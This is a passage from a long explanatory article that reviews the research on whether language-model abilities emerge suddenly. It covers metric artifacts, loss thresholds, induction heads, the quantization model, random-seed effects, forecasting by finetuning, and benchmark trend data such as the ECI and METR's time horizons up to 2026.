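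Quanta Magazine (2024) also reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. These replies do not refute the paper's experiments, but they separate sharpness from unpredictability, two properties that Schaeffer and colleagues had named together. Changing the metric can remove the sharpness once the results are known, but it helps with prediction only if someone picks the right metric beforehand.

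### A threshold in pretraining loss

The most direct experimental challenge came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size.

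Models of different sizes then fell on the same curve. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on less did equally well if they had reached the same loss. On eight of the test sets, including reading comprehension, common sense and factual questions, scores rose smoothly from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

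Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring was responsible for the threshold. For MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the threshold stayed at the same place. They also tried the Brier score, which improved even before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But both tests offer four options, and a model that ignores the question and gives each option a probability of one quarter gets a Brier score of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75. The models did no better than that until the loss fell to 2.2, so their earlier gains had only brought them up to the level of guessing with equal probabilities.

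This is good evidence that scoring does not explain everything, but it has limits. The researchers reported the continuous measures only for the two exam benchmarks, not for the mathematics problems, where the final answer has to match exactly. They also found that performance improves gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. In their formula, performance stays at chance while the loss is above the threshold and rises as the loss falls below it, so a model with a loss just below 2.2 is only slightly better than guessing.

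Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This addresses a weakness in the 2022 thresholds, which were set in training compute. The same compute can produce different losses depending on how developers divide it between a larger model and more text, so an ability with a sharp threshold in loss may not have one in compute.

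The 2.2 threshold is of no use outside this experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens. Figures from different companies therefore can't be compared directly. Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of post-training. Du and colleagues note that training a model to follow instructions can raise its scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Reasoning, the third unlock in the usual catalog, also came from post-training, so the thresholds are of little use for understanding it. Du and colleagues do not promise that larger models will meet new tipping points.

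### What emergence means in complexity science

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, have a different complaint. They think machine learning researchers use the word "emergence" without most of its meaning.

In their field, emergence happens when a system becomes organised in a way that permits a shorter description. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without following a single molecule. The large-scale description leaves out nearly all the detail and still predicts what will happen. Nothing about this has to be sudden. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and use the word when at least some of them hold:

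- a new organisation appears as the number of parts grows
- the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the change brings a new organisation
- the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them
- it discovers new basic elements for encoding regularities
- it can use what it learned on one task to do others.

A jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition meets none of these by itself. It would count if researchers looked inside the model and found, for example, that a compact procedure for adding had replaced many separately memorised sums. Training makes such claims harder to establish. When water freezes, identical molecules following simple rules produce the structure of ice, whereas a language model takes in an enormous amount of structure from human writing and training adjusts each of its parts individually. Krakauer and colleagues think "learning"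 is often the better word for the result of that training.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) agrees that the steepness of a curve is a poor test, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if people had only ever built very large models, they would never have seen a small one fail, so they could not call any ability emergent under the 2022 definition, even though the abilities would be the same. He considers abilities emergent because they arise from the interaction of huge numbers of simple units and nobody can work them out from a description of each unit.

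Havlík also responds to Lu and colleagues (2024), who argued that supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language. He replies that the prompt is an input like any other, so whatever the model does with it is still the model's doing. That is a fair reason to credit the model with the ability, but Lu and colleagues' account still matters for dating it. If larger models mostly become better at using examples, scores on many different tasks may rise together for that one reason.

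Here are the definitions side by side.

| Definition used by | An ability is emergent if | Does the score have to jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | Not in the wording, but their examples do |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, for the claim they dispute | it changes sharply and unpredictably with scale | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it | No, but it has to leave chance level at some point |
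| Krakauer and colleagues | the model succeeds by means of new, compact internal representations | No |
| Havlík | it arises from many interacting units and nobody can deduce it from them | No |

Havlík's definition is too broad to help with counting, since almost anything a large network learns would meet it. The definition from complexity science is much stricter. Applying it to "language" would require finding the internal representations behind thousands of different skills, and a forecaster compiling a catalog doesn't have that information.

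### Where the debate stood in 2026

By 2026 GPT-3's trouble with three-digit sums was history, but the argument it started was still going.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (April 2026) stays close to the Stanford position and attributes the apparent sharpness largely to metrics such as accuracy. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (May 2026) adds another way testing can hide progress. It cites Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that further training on a task can bring out abilities that a smaller model has but cannot show when prompted.

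Other work from the same year supports the opposite view. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on narrow tasks and saw the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, rise sharply during training. In October, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the suddenness as contested. In a survey published in November, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that as models grow, they develop reasoning that researchers cannot yet trace.

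Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, sorts apparent jumps into three groups. Some come from the metric. Others are genuine but blurred transitions that would sharpen as models approached an idealised infinite size. In the third group, the model has formed a new internal mechanism. Before accepting a claim of emergence, Zhao would replace exact match with a continuous score where possible, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, and look for a change inside the model that comes before the change in score. Zhao would also separate easy questions from hard ones, because an average can hide steady improvement. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard. If scores on the easy half fall from 60% to 40% while those on the hard half rise from 20% to 40%, the average stays at 40%. When scores on the easy half stop falling, the average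 rises sharply, although the hard half has been improving steadily throughout.

The evidence best fits the view that some jumps come from the metric and others are real. Rescoring the same outputs removed the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic, so the metric must explain those. Rescoring did not remove the threshold on MMLU in Du and colleagues' models. It is unclear how common each kind is, partly because researchers picked the famous examples for their striking curves. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some jumps would appear by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (their paper says about a million).

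Outsiders can't easily use the best current models to settle whether abilities appear suddenly with size. They would need a family of models in closely spaced sizes, with known training compute and access to the probabilities behind each answer. The compute figures are missing, and a company's cheaper models may differ from its best one in much more than size.

### Was language one event?

All these experiments concern narrow tasks, while a catalog entry like "language" covers thousands of such tasks. Knowing whether the ability to do each task appeared suddenly or smoothly is not enough to tell whether all those abilities appeared together.

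Suppose language consists of 100 skills, and each appears instantly at points spread evenly over three orders of magnitude of compute. The average score then gains one point for every 7% increase in compute, and its graph against the logarithm of compute is practically a straight line. Zhao describes a similar model of learning, in which networks pick up discrete skills in order of how often the training data require them, and the overall loss falls smoothly while individual rare skills appear abruptly. Conversely, a hundred skills could each improve smoothly and still become useful at about the same time because they all depend on a shared ability, such as following examples in a prompt. Forecasters could reasonably count that as one event even though no curve jumps.

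The thresholds from 2022 look more like the first picture. Leaving aside the special techniques, they range from 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for recognising toxic comments to 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Word in Context, a factor of about 190. Compute growing fivefold a year would cover that range in a little over three years, about as long as Besiroglu allows for a whole unlock. But the figures come from different model families, and the tasks are hardly a fair sample of language tasks, because they became famous for how long models failed at them.

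For a proper test, researchers would choose a broad sample of language tasks before anybody saw the results, run one closely spaced family of models on all of them, and check whether the thresholds bunch together. Du and colleagues came closest, with 12 test sets and one training recipe. Thresholds coincided on four of the sets, which is the best sign in these studies that different abilities can arrive together. However, two of the four are Chinese counterparts of the other two, so the coincidence is only between exam questions and mathematical word problems. On the other eight sets, which are closer to what people mean by understanding language, the models improved from the beginning of the curve and showed no threshold.

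## What do controlled training runs show about sudden learning?

Tests of a finished model show which abilities it has, but not how it acquired them. To see an ability form, researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training and test each one. With small models, they can also repeat a run hundreds of times, or alter one part of the network and train it again. Using these methods, they have found that some abilities appear within a short stretch of training, and have occasionally traced the change to particular parts of the network.

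### A sudden change early in training

The best-known case is a mechanism for copying patterns from earlier in a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it in 34 transformers at Anthropic. Every transformer contains attention heads, components that let the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Suppose a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again. If each word is one token, two heads in different layers produce the prediction "Dursley" as follows:

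1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it. "Dursley" now carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer searches the text so far for a token that followed "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which raises its probability as the next word.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred together in training. It is a simple form of in-context learning, a term that covers any use of earlier text, not just examples in a prompt.

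Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the gap was less than 0.15 nats (the usual unit of loss) until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, so the model gave a typical correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early on. The gap stayed there for the rest of training and was about the same in models of different sizes. For the large models, the change came roughly 1–2% of the way through training.

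Induction heads formed during the same period. The models also got worse at some predictions. For example, at the first mention of "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, they now predicted that "Dursley" would follow "Mrs", as it had earlier in the text.

Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. One-layer models never improved suddenly, as expected if the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the first experiment, the researchers changed the design so that every head could use information about the previous token directly. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than before. In the second, the researchers removed the induction heads from small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

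The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers did not remove heads from them and had as few as 15 checkpoints to compare. Something else, such as learning to combine information across layers, may have produced both the induction heads and other ways of using context.

This change does not occur at a fixed amount of compute. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for it in Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. Models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters all changed between the same two checkpoints, at about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the largest model had used about six times as much compute as the smallest when it changed.

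### How small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Induction heads are unusual because their formation shows up as a bump in the overall loss. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic, for example, would change the loss far too little to see. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggested in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the whole smooth loss curve might consist of steps too small to see individually.

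They assume that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the chance that the k-th skill helps with a random prediction is

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, a model that has learned the first n skills has a loss of

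L(n) ≈ L(∞) + c · n^−α,

where c is a constant and L(∞) is the loss that would remain after learning every skill. The removable part of the loss therefore falls as a smooth power law, although each skill arrives all at once.

If α = 1, the second skill is useful a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often.

| Skills learned | Removable loss still left | Reduction in what is left from one more skill |
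|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

Between 10 and 1,000 skills, each tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by nearly a factor of ten. The effect of learning the thousandth skill would be too small to notice in the total loss. The curve for real language models is much flatter. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia. At that value, even a thousandfold increase in the number of skills would remove less than half of the remaining loss.

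One test of the idea used an artificial problem made up of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to determine whether three particular positions contained an odd or even number of ones. It had to learn which positions mattered, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the average loss across all puzzles fell smoothly, as predicted.

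That shows the mechanism can work when researchers build the data to suit it. On ordinary text, the Pythia models' loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, though they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete units. They also tried to identify skills by grouping similar predictions, and compared the group sizes with the theory's predictions. The slope was −1.24 and the predicted slope was −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this hardly tests the theory.

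Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provided better evidence in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They recorded the loss on individual tokens in their contexts during more than 110 training runs on real text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. These drops became less frequent as training went on, roughly following a power law. The researchers could reproduce how fast the total loss fell from the timing and average shape of the drops.

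Wang and colleagues found each token's drop in loss by fitting an S-shaped curve with one main step, so their method would tend to miss a token that improved in several stages. The match with the total loss is more convincing than the individual fits. They also used the timing to give more weight to text the model was about to learn, and the loss on unseen text fell 11% faster.

Researchers still use the quantization model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, treats language modelling as many discrete tasks and applies the model to the training efficiency of a new network design. Other papers have found problems with its details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the power law in frequencies but suggests that networks learn many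 skills gradually and in parallel.

Skills may also depend on one another, which the model leaves out. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. The models usually learned the parts before the combination. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

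This consistency disappeared when Liu and colleagues defined success relative to each model's own best score instead of by a fixed accuracy threshold. They also ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, which may have raised the correlation. The result still fits Besiroglu's point that reasoning looked like a simple addition only once models had everything it depended on.

His constant rate is harder to reconcile with Michaud and colleagues' quantization model. In that model, the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size adds about ten times as many skills as the one before, though rarer ones. For the number of unlocks per tenfold increase to stay constant, each unlock would have to be a broad group of skills. A group would seem to arrive suddenly if its skills were useful about equally often, because the network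 would then learn them close together.

### The same recipe with different luck

Training starts with random connection strengths and usually goes through the data in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so researchers can repeat a run and change only the seed. They seldom do this with large models because of the cost.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. On a similar counting task, scores jumped suddenly with size in one series of models and rose almost in a straight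 line in another, although only the seeds differed.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a researcher trains five models, each larger than the last, whose chances of learning a task are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. There is a 57% chance that the smaller models will all fail and the larger ones will all succeed. This looks like a sharp threshold, and it could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In most other cases, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

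The addition experiment also had a real threshold. Very successful runs appeared only in models with at least three layers, and the models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the two groups, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error instead. They also found them in a more realistic setting. Taking a Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5 billion parameters, they reset its last attention layer and output layer at random, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. They did this with 80 seeds for each mixture:

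- With 5% exam questions, nearly every model scored about 0% because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format.
- With 10%, one group still scored about 0%, while the rest scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more.
- With more than 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or more.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded with every seed at 10%. Larger models and more relevant data therefore both made success more likely. However, the models suddenly learned only to answer in the right format, which is much less than knowing the subjects in the exam.

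### Why some patterns are hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause of this randomness in Pythia models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model was given a string followed by a copy with the last token missing, and had to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at both 160 and 410 million parameters did. Models of the same size learned the task at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

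The researchers compared the last checkpoint before each change with the first one after it. They imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one. These patterns determine which tokens the model draws on. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could already do much of the rest of the task once it used the right tokens.

Networks have trouble finding the right tokens when only a few out of many matter. In one artificial task, each output depended on certain cells of a row. Networks could learn every version with 8 cells, but with 32 they almost always failed to learn within 10,000 training steps, unless each output depended on just one cell or on all of them. In another task, networks made no progress with rows of 512 cells, but learned almost immediately when the researchers steered the networks' attention to the right cells.

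Adding attention heads helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues think each head may be another chance to find the right pattern, which would explain why larger models succeed more often. Their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The researchers also tracked one prompt at a time. Performance on different prompts for the same task changed at different times, so an average over many prompts would have risen more gradually.

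Some changes don't depend on the random seed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that nine 160-million-parameter Pythia models, each trained with a different seed, all temporarily did worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. Wang and colleagues likewise found that loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times in different runs.

Chance may matter less as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) still found large differences in benchmark scores between seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the models saw the same data in the same order.

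### Predicting a jump before it happens

If an ability depends partly on chance and does not show in the scores beforehand, forecasters need some other sign that it is coming. Finetuning, or further training on the task itself, can provide one by bringing out abilities that a model does not yet show when prompted. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that the more finetuning examples they used, the weaker a model could be and still show the ability.

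They turned this into a forecast with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models:

1. They took checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which did little or no better than chance when prompted normally.
2. They finetuned these checkpoints on different numbers of examples and noted the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise.
3. They fitted a curve to show how this point moved with the number of examples, D. Its formula was E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C, where E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.
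4. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which a model should show the ability without finetuning.

Snell and colleagues then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The error was less than 0.1 nats on all four benchmarks. They also left out the more advanced checkpoints to test how early the method would have worked. It could predict results across a 4.3-fold increase in compute for MMLU, 3.9-fold for GSM8K, 2.3-fold for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9-fold for common-sense questions. With compute growing fivefold a year, this gives about five to eleven months' notice. These ranges are much shorter than the thousandfold intervals used in Besiroglu's rate.

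An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. The researchers used the method to predict when a larger version of Meta's LLaMA 2 would start to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They predicted this would happen at a loss only 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, and estimated that reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters. They could not check the prediction because Meta's largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion parameters. In their main tests, which used smaller models, 0.1 nats meant a smaller difference in size because loss falls faster at smaller sizes.

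Howe tried to forecast when a sudden change would occur within a single run. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. They learned to copy repeated patterns between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head, which induction heads rely on, formed about 975 steps earlier. Howe used the first 15 runs to set a rule that predicted the change within a 300-step window, then tested it on the other 15. Before further tests with new settings, he published the exact rule he would use.

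| Test | Runs in which the change fell inside the predicted window |
|---|---|
| Same settings, other seeds | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 |

The overall loss could rank the runs from earliest to latest equally well, but it gave only about 50 steps' warning. The previous-token head gave more warning, and a 300-step window is much narrower than the 1,750 steps over which the changes were spread.

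Howe had to revise the rule because the gap more than doubled when he halved the learning rate or the amount of text in each training step. The new version predicts that the change will come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the warning sign appears. If the sign appears at step 5,000, the window runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800. This window is about four times as wide as the original, so five correct predictions out of five are less impressive.

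Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability, to test the rule for false alarms. The simple rule raised false alarms in all ten of these runs that used a language where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons. A version that also required early signs of copying in the model's output raised none. The demonstration is careful, but it used tiny models and covers only one ability, whose forerunner researchers had already identified. Howe notes that researchers know of no such forerunner for most abilities people worry about, and that frontier developers have only one run of each model to learn from.

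### What this means for dates and thresholds in the record

Most graphs of ability against scale show one training run at each model size, so the compute figure for a historical milestone is the amount used in a run that happened to succeed. With a different random seed, a smaller model might have reached the milestone, or a larger one might have failed. A minimum scale may still exist, as a minimum number of layers did for the addition task, but a single run cannot show what it is.

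First demonstrations are especially likely to be lucky runs. If ten developers each train a model that has a 10% chance of gaining an ability, and their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed and be recorded as the first demonstration. As more developers train models of a given size, first demonstrations will tend to come at lower levels of compute, even if nobody improves the methods.

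Luck should matter less for an ability as broad as language. If an unlock consists of 100 skills and a model has an independent 50% chance of learning each one, it will usually learn between 40 and 60, so the overall result will vary little between training runs. But if all 100 skills depend on one mechanism, as many uses of context may depend on induction heads, the model could gain or miss most of them together. None of these experiments tested the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, so it is unclear which case better describes the third unlock.

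## Has frontier progress moved in jumps or along a trend?

Small models can gain an ability abruptly during training, but a catalog of unlocks is a claim about the best systems of each year. If a few large jumps produced most of the progress since 2012, they should be visible in a plot of the best results against time. An improvement counts as a jump only if the earlier trend did not predict it, so researchers also have to measure the trend.

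### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps, which it called discontinuities, in the history of technology. It measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the world's longest bridge span is 500 metres and the record has been growing by 5 metres a year. A year later, a bridge with a 605-metre span opens. At the earlier rate, the record would have been 505 metres, so the new bridge is 100 metres, or 20 years of progress, ahead of the trend. AI Impacts looked mainly for discontinuities of more than ten years.

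| Measure | Discontinuities found |
|---|---|
| Longest bridge span | Eight of more than 10 years, four of them more than 100 |
| Speed of transatlantic passenger travel | At least seven of more than 10 years, two of them more than 100 |
| Brightest artificial light | One of about 1,000 years (argon flashes) |
| Slowing of light in a material | 22 years in 1995 and 37 years in 1999 |
| Particle accelerator energy | None of more than 10 years |
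| US deaths from syphilis | None of more than 10 years |

Some technologies have had several large jumps, but the number found depends partly on how the trend is drawn. Only five of the eight jumps in bridge span still counted as jumps after slight changes to the extrapolation.

Syphilis is the most useful case for thinking about unlocks because it shows that a qualitative change in what people can do need not produce a jump in the metric being tracked. Penicillin was a new kind of treatment, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

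Measuring in years also makes jumps look small in fast-moving fields. If a quantity doubles every decade, a sudden hundredfold improvement equals 66 years of progress. If it doubles every year, the same improvement equals less than seven years and falls below AI Impacts' threshold. AI moves fast, so a jump that felt enormous to the people who saw it might equal only a year or two of progress.

### One scale for many benchmarks

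To apply this method to AI, a forecaster needs one measure that covers many years. Most benchmarks are too hard for any model at first, and a year or two later too easy to separate the best ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)),

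where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 4, a model half a unit better scores 88% and one a full unit better scores 98%, after which the benchmark can hardly register further progress.

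Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models scored on different tests can be compared through other models scored on both. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

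Epoch AI, where most of this team worked, maintains an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150.

The index covers only part of the usual catalog. It leaves out game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which were never tested on language benchmarks. It barely covers the language unlock, because few tests from 2019 and 2020 are still comparable with later ones. For one analysis, Epoch AI extended the series back to December 2021. The largest gain by a new record holder in that series came in March 2022, when GPT-3.5 scored nearly nine points more than the previous best model, released seven weeks earlier. This gain could reflect the language unlock, but the 90% intervals for the two scores overlap almost completely. The launch of ChatGPT eight months later does not show up in the series because the index records when models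 were released, not products.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measure goes back further. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that METR calculates it by finding out how long people take to do each task and estimating how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons for 80% success are shorter than the usual 50% horizons, but they grow in much the same way.

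The table gives METR's results up to the end of 2025, from the data Epoch AI used.

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 30 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
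| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every six and a half months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, every nine months from GPT-4 to o1-preview, and every four months from o1-preview to Opus 4.5. METR's first published estimate, in 2025, was one doubling every seven months over the whole period. In 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate for recent models became roughly tenfold growth a year, or one doubling every three and a half months.

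The reasoning unlock is not visible in the time-horizon series at the date the catalog gives for it. The new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, came out six weeks after o1-preview and had a longer horizon. The biggest step in the series came earlier, with GPT-4, whose horizon was about nine times that of the GPT-3.5 version METR tested.

The tasks are mostly software engineering and similar technical work, so the horizon is weak evidence about other jobs. It also becomes less precise as models improve, because METR has few tasks long enough that the models fail them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than twenty.

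### What reasoning models changed

On a plot, a one-off jump in level and a lasting change in slope look alike for a while. Suppose an index has been rising by 6 points a year, and it either jumps by 5 points and then continues at 6 a year, or starts rising by 14 a year without a jump. After seven and a half months, it is up 8.75 points in both cases. After two years, it is up 17 points in the first case and 28 in the second.

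The difference between a jump in level and a steeper slope matters for counting unlocks. One would expect a jump from a single unlock that arrives and is then complete. After the slope steepens, each year brings more progress than the years before the change, so a rate measured earlier will be too low.

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting reasoning models and the record-setting non-reasoning models, using data up to the end of August 2026. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had been gaining 6.4 points a year, so the jump was equal to about nine months of progress.

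That estimate uses results that nobody had in September 2024. A forecaster at the time could have drawn a line through the five record holders from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This line rises by only 2.3 points a year, because models had barely improved on GPT-4 for a year. It predicts 129.2 points for the day o1-mini came out, but o1-mini scored 136.6, which puts it more than three years ahead of the line. This larger figure depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain by several points either way. Both figures are well below AI Impacts' ten years.

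Comparing models built on the same pretraining gives cleaner evidence of a jump in level. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and R1, the reasoning model built from it, scored 139.7 less than a month later. That gain of 6.6 points is about what ordinary models gained in a year. In July 2025 Alibaba released reasoning and ordinary versions of the same Qwen3 model within days of each other, and the reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher.

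The slope also more than doubled. The line through the reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and by June 2026 it had held for 21 months. If reasoning had brought a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, the best model that month would have scored about 148, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, tested this more formally by comparing eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Each was fitted to the early part of the record and then judged on how well it predicted the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating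 curves did nearly as well, so the data do not prove that there was a sharp break.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task, though Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress did accelerate emphasise mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress therefore seems to have sped up in some kinds of work rather than in all of them.

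The acceleration seems to start too early. When Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet, the best meeting point was April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Ho and colleagues also found a break in the spring of 2024. Requiring the lines to meet probably explains much of this, because such a fit cannot represent a jump and starts the steeper line sooner instead. If the separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models are extended backwards, they cross in February 2024.

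Breaks in a trend are also easy to detect by mistake. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time. In their real data, the slope rose 1.95-fold, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for flagging an acceleration.

### Faster in 2025, but without very large jumps

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that bigger training runs and much more reinforcement learning might bring a leap, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. In an August review for Redwood just after GPT-5 came out, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and about 210 days over the longer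 record. Progress in 2025 was therefore around 50% faster than the historical rate, but it "didn't involve any very large jumps", even though several training runs had been much larger than GPT-4's.

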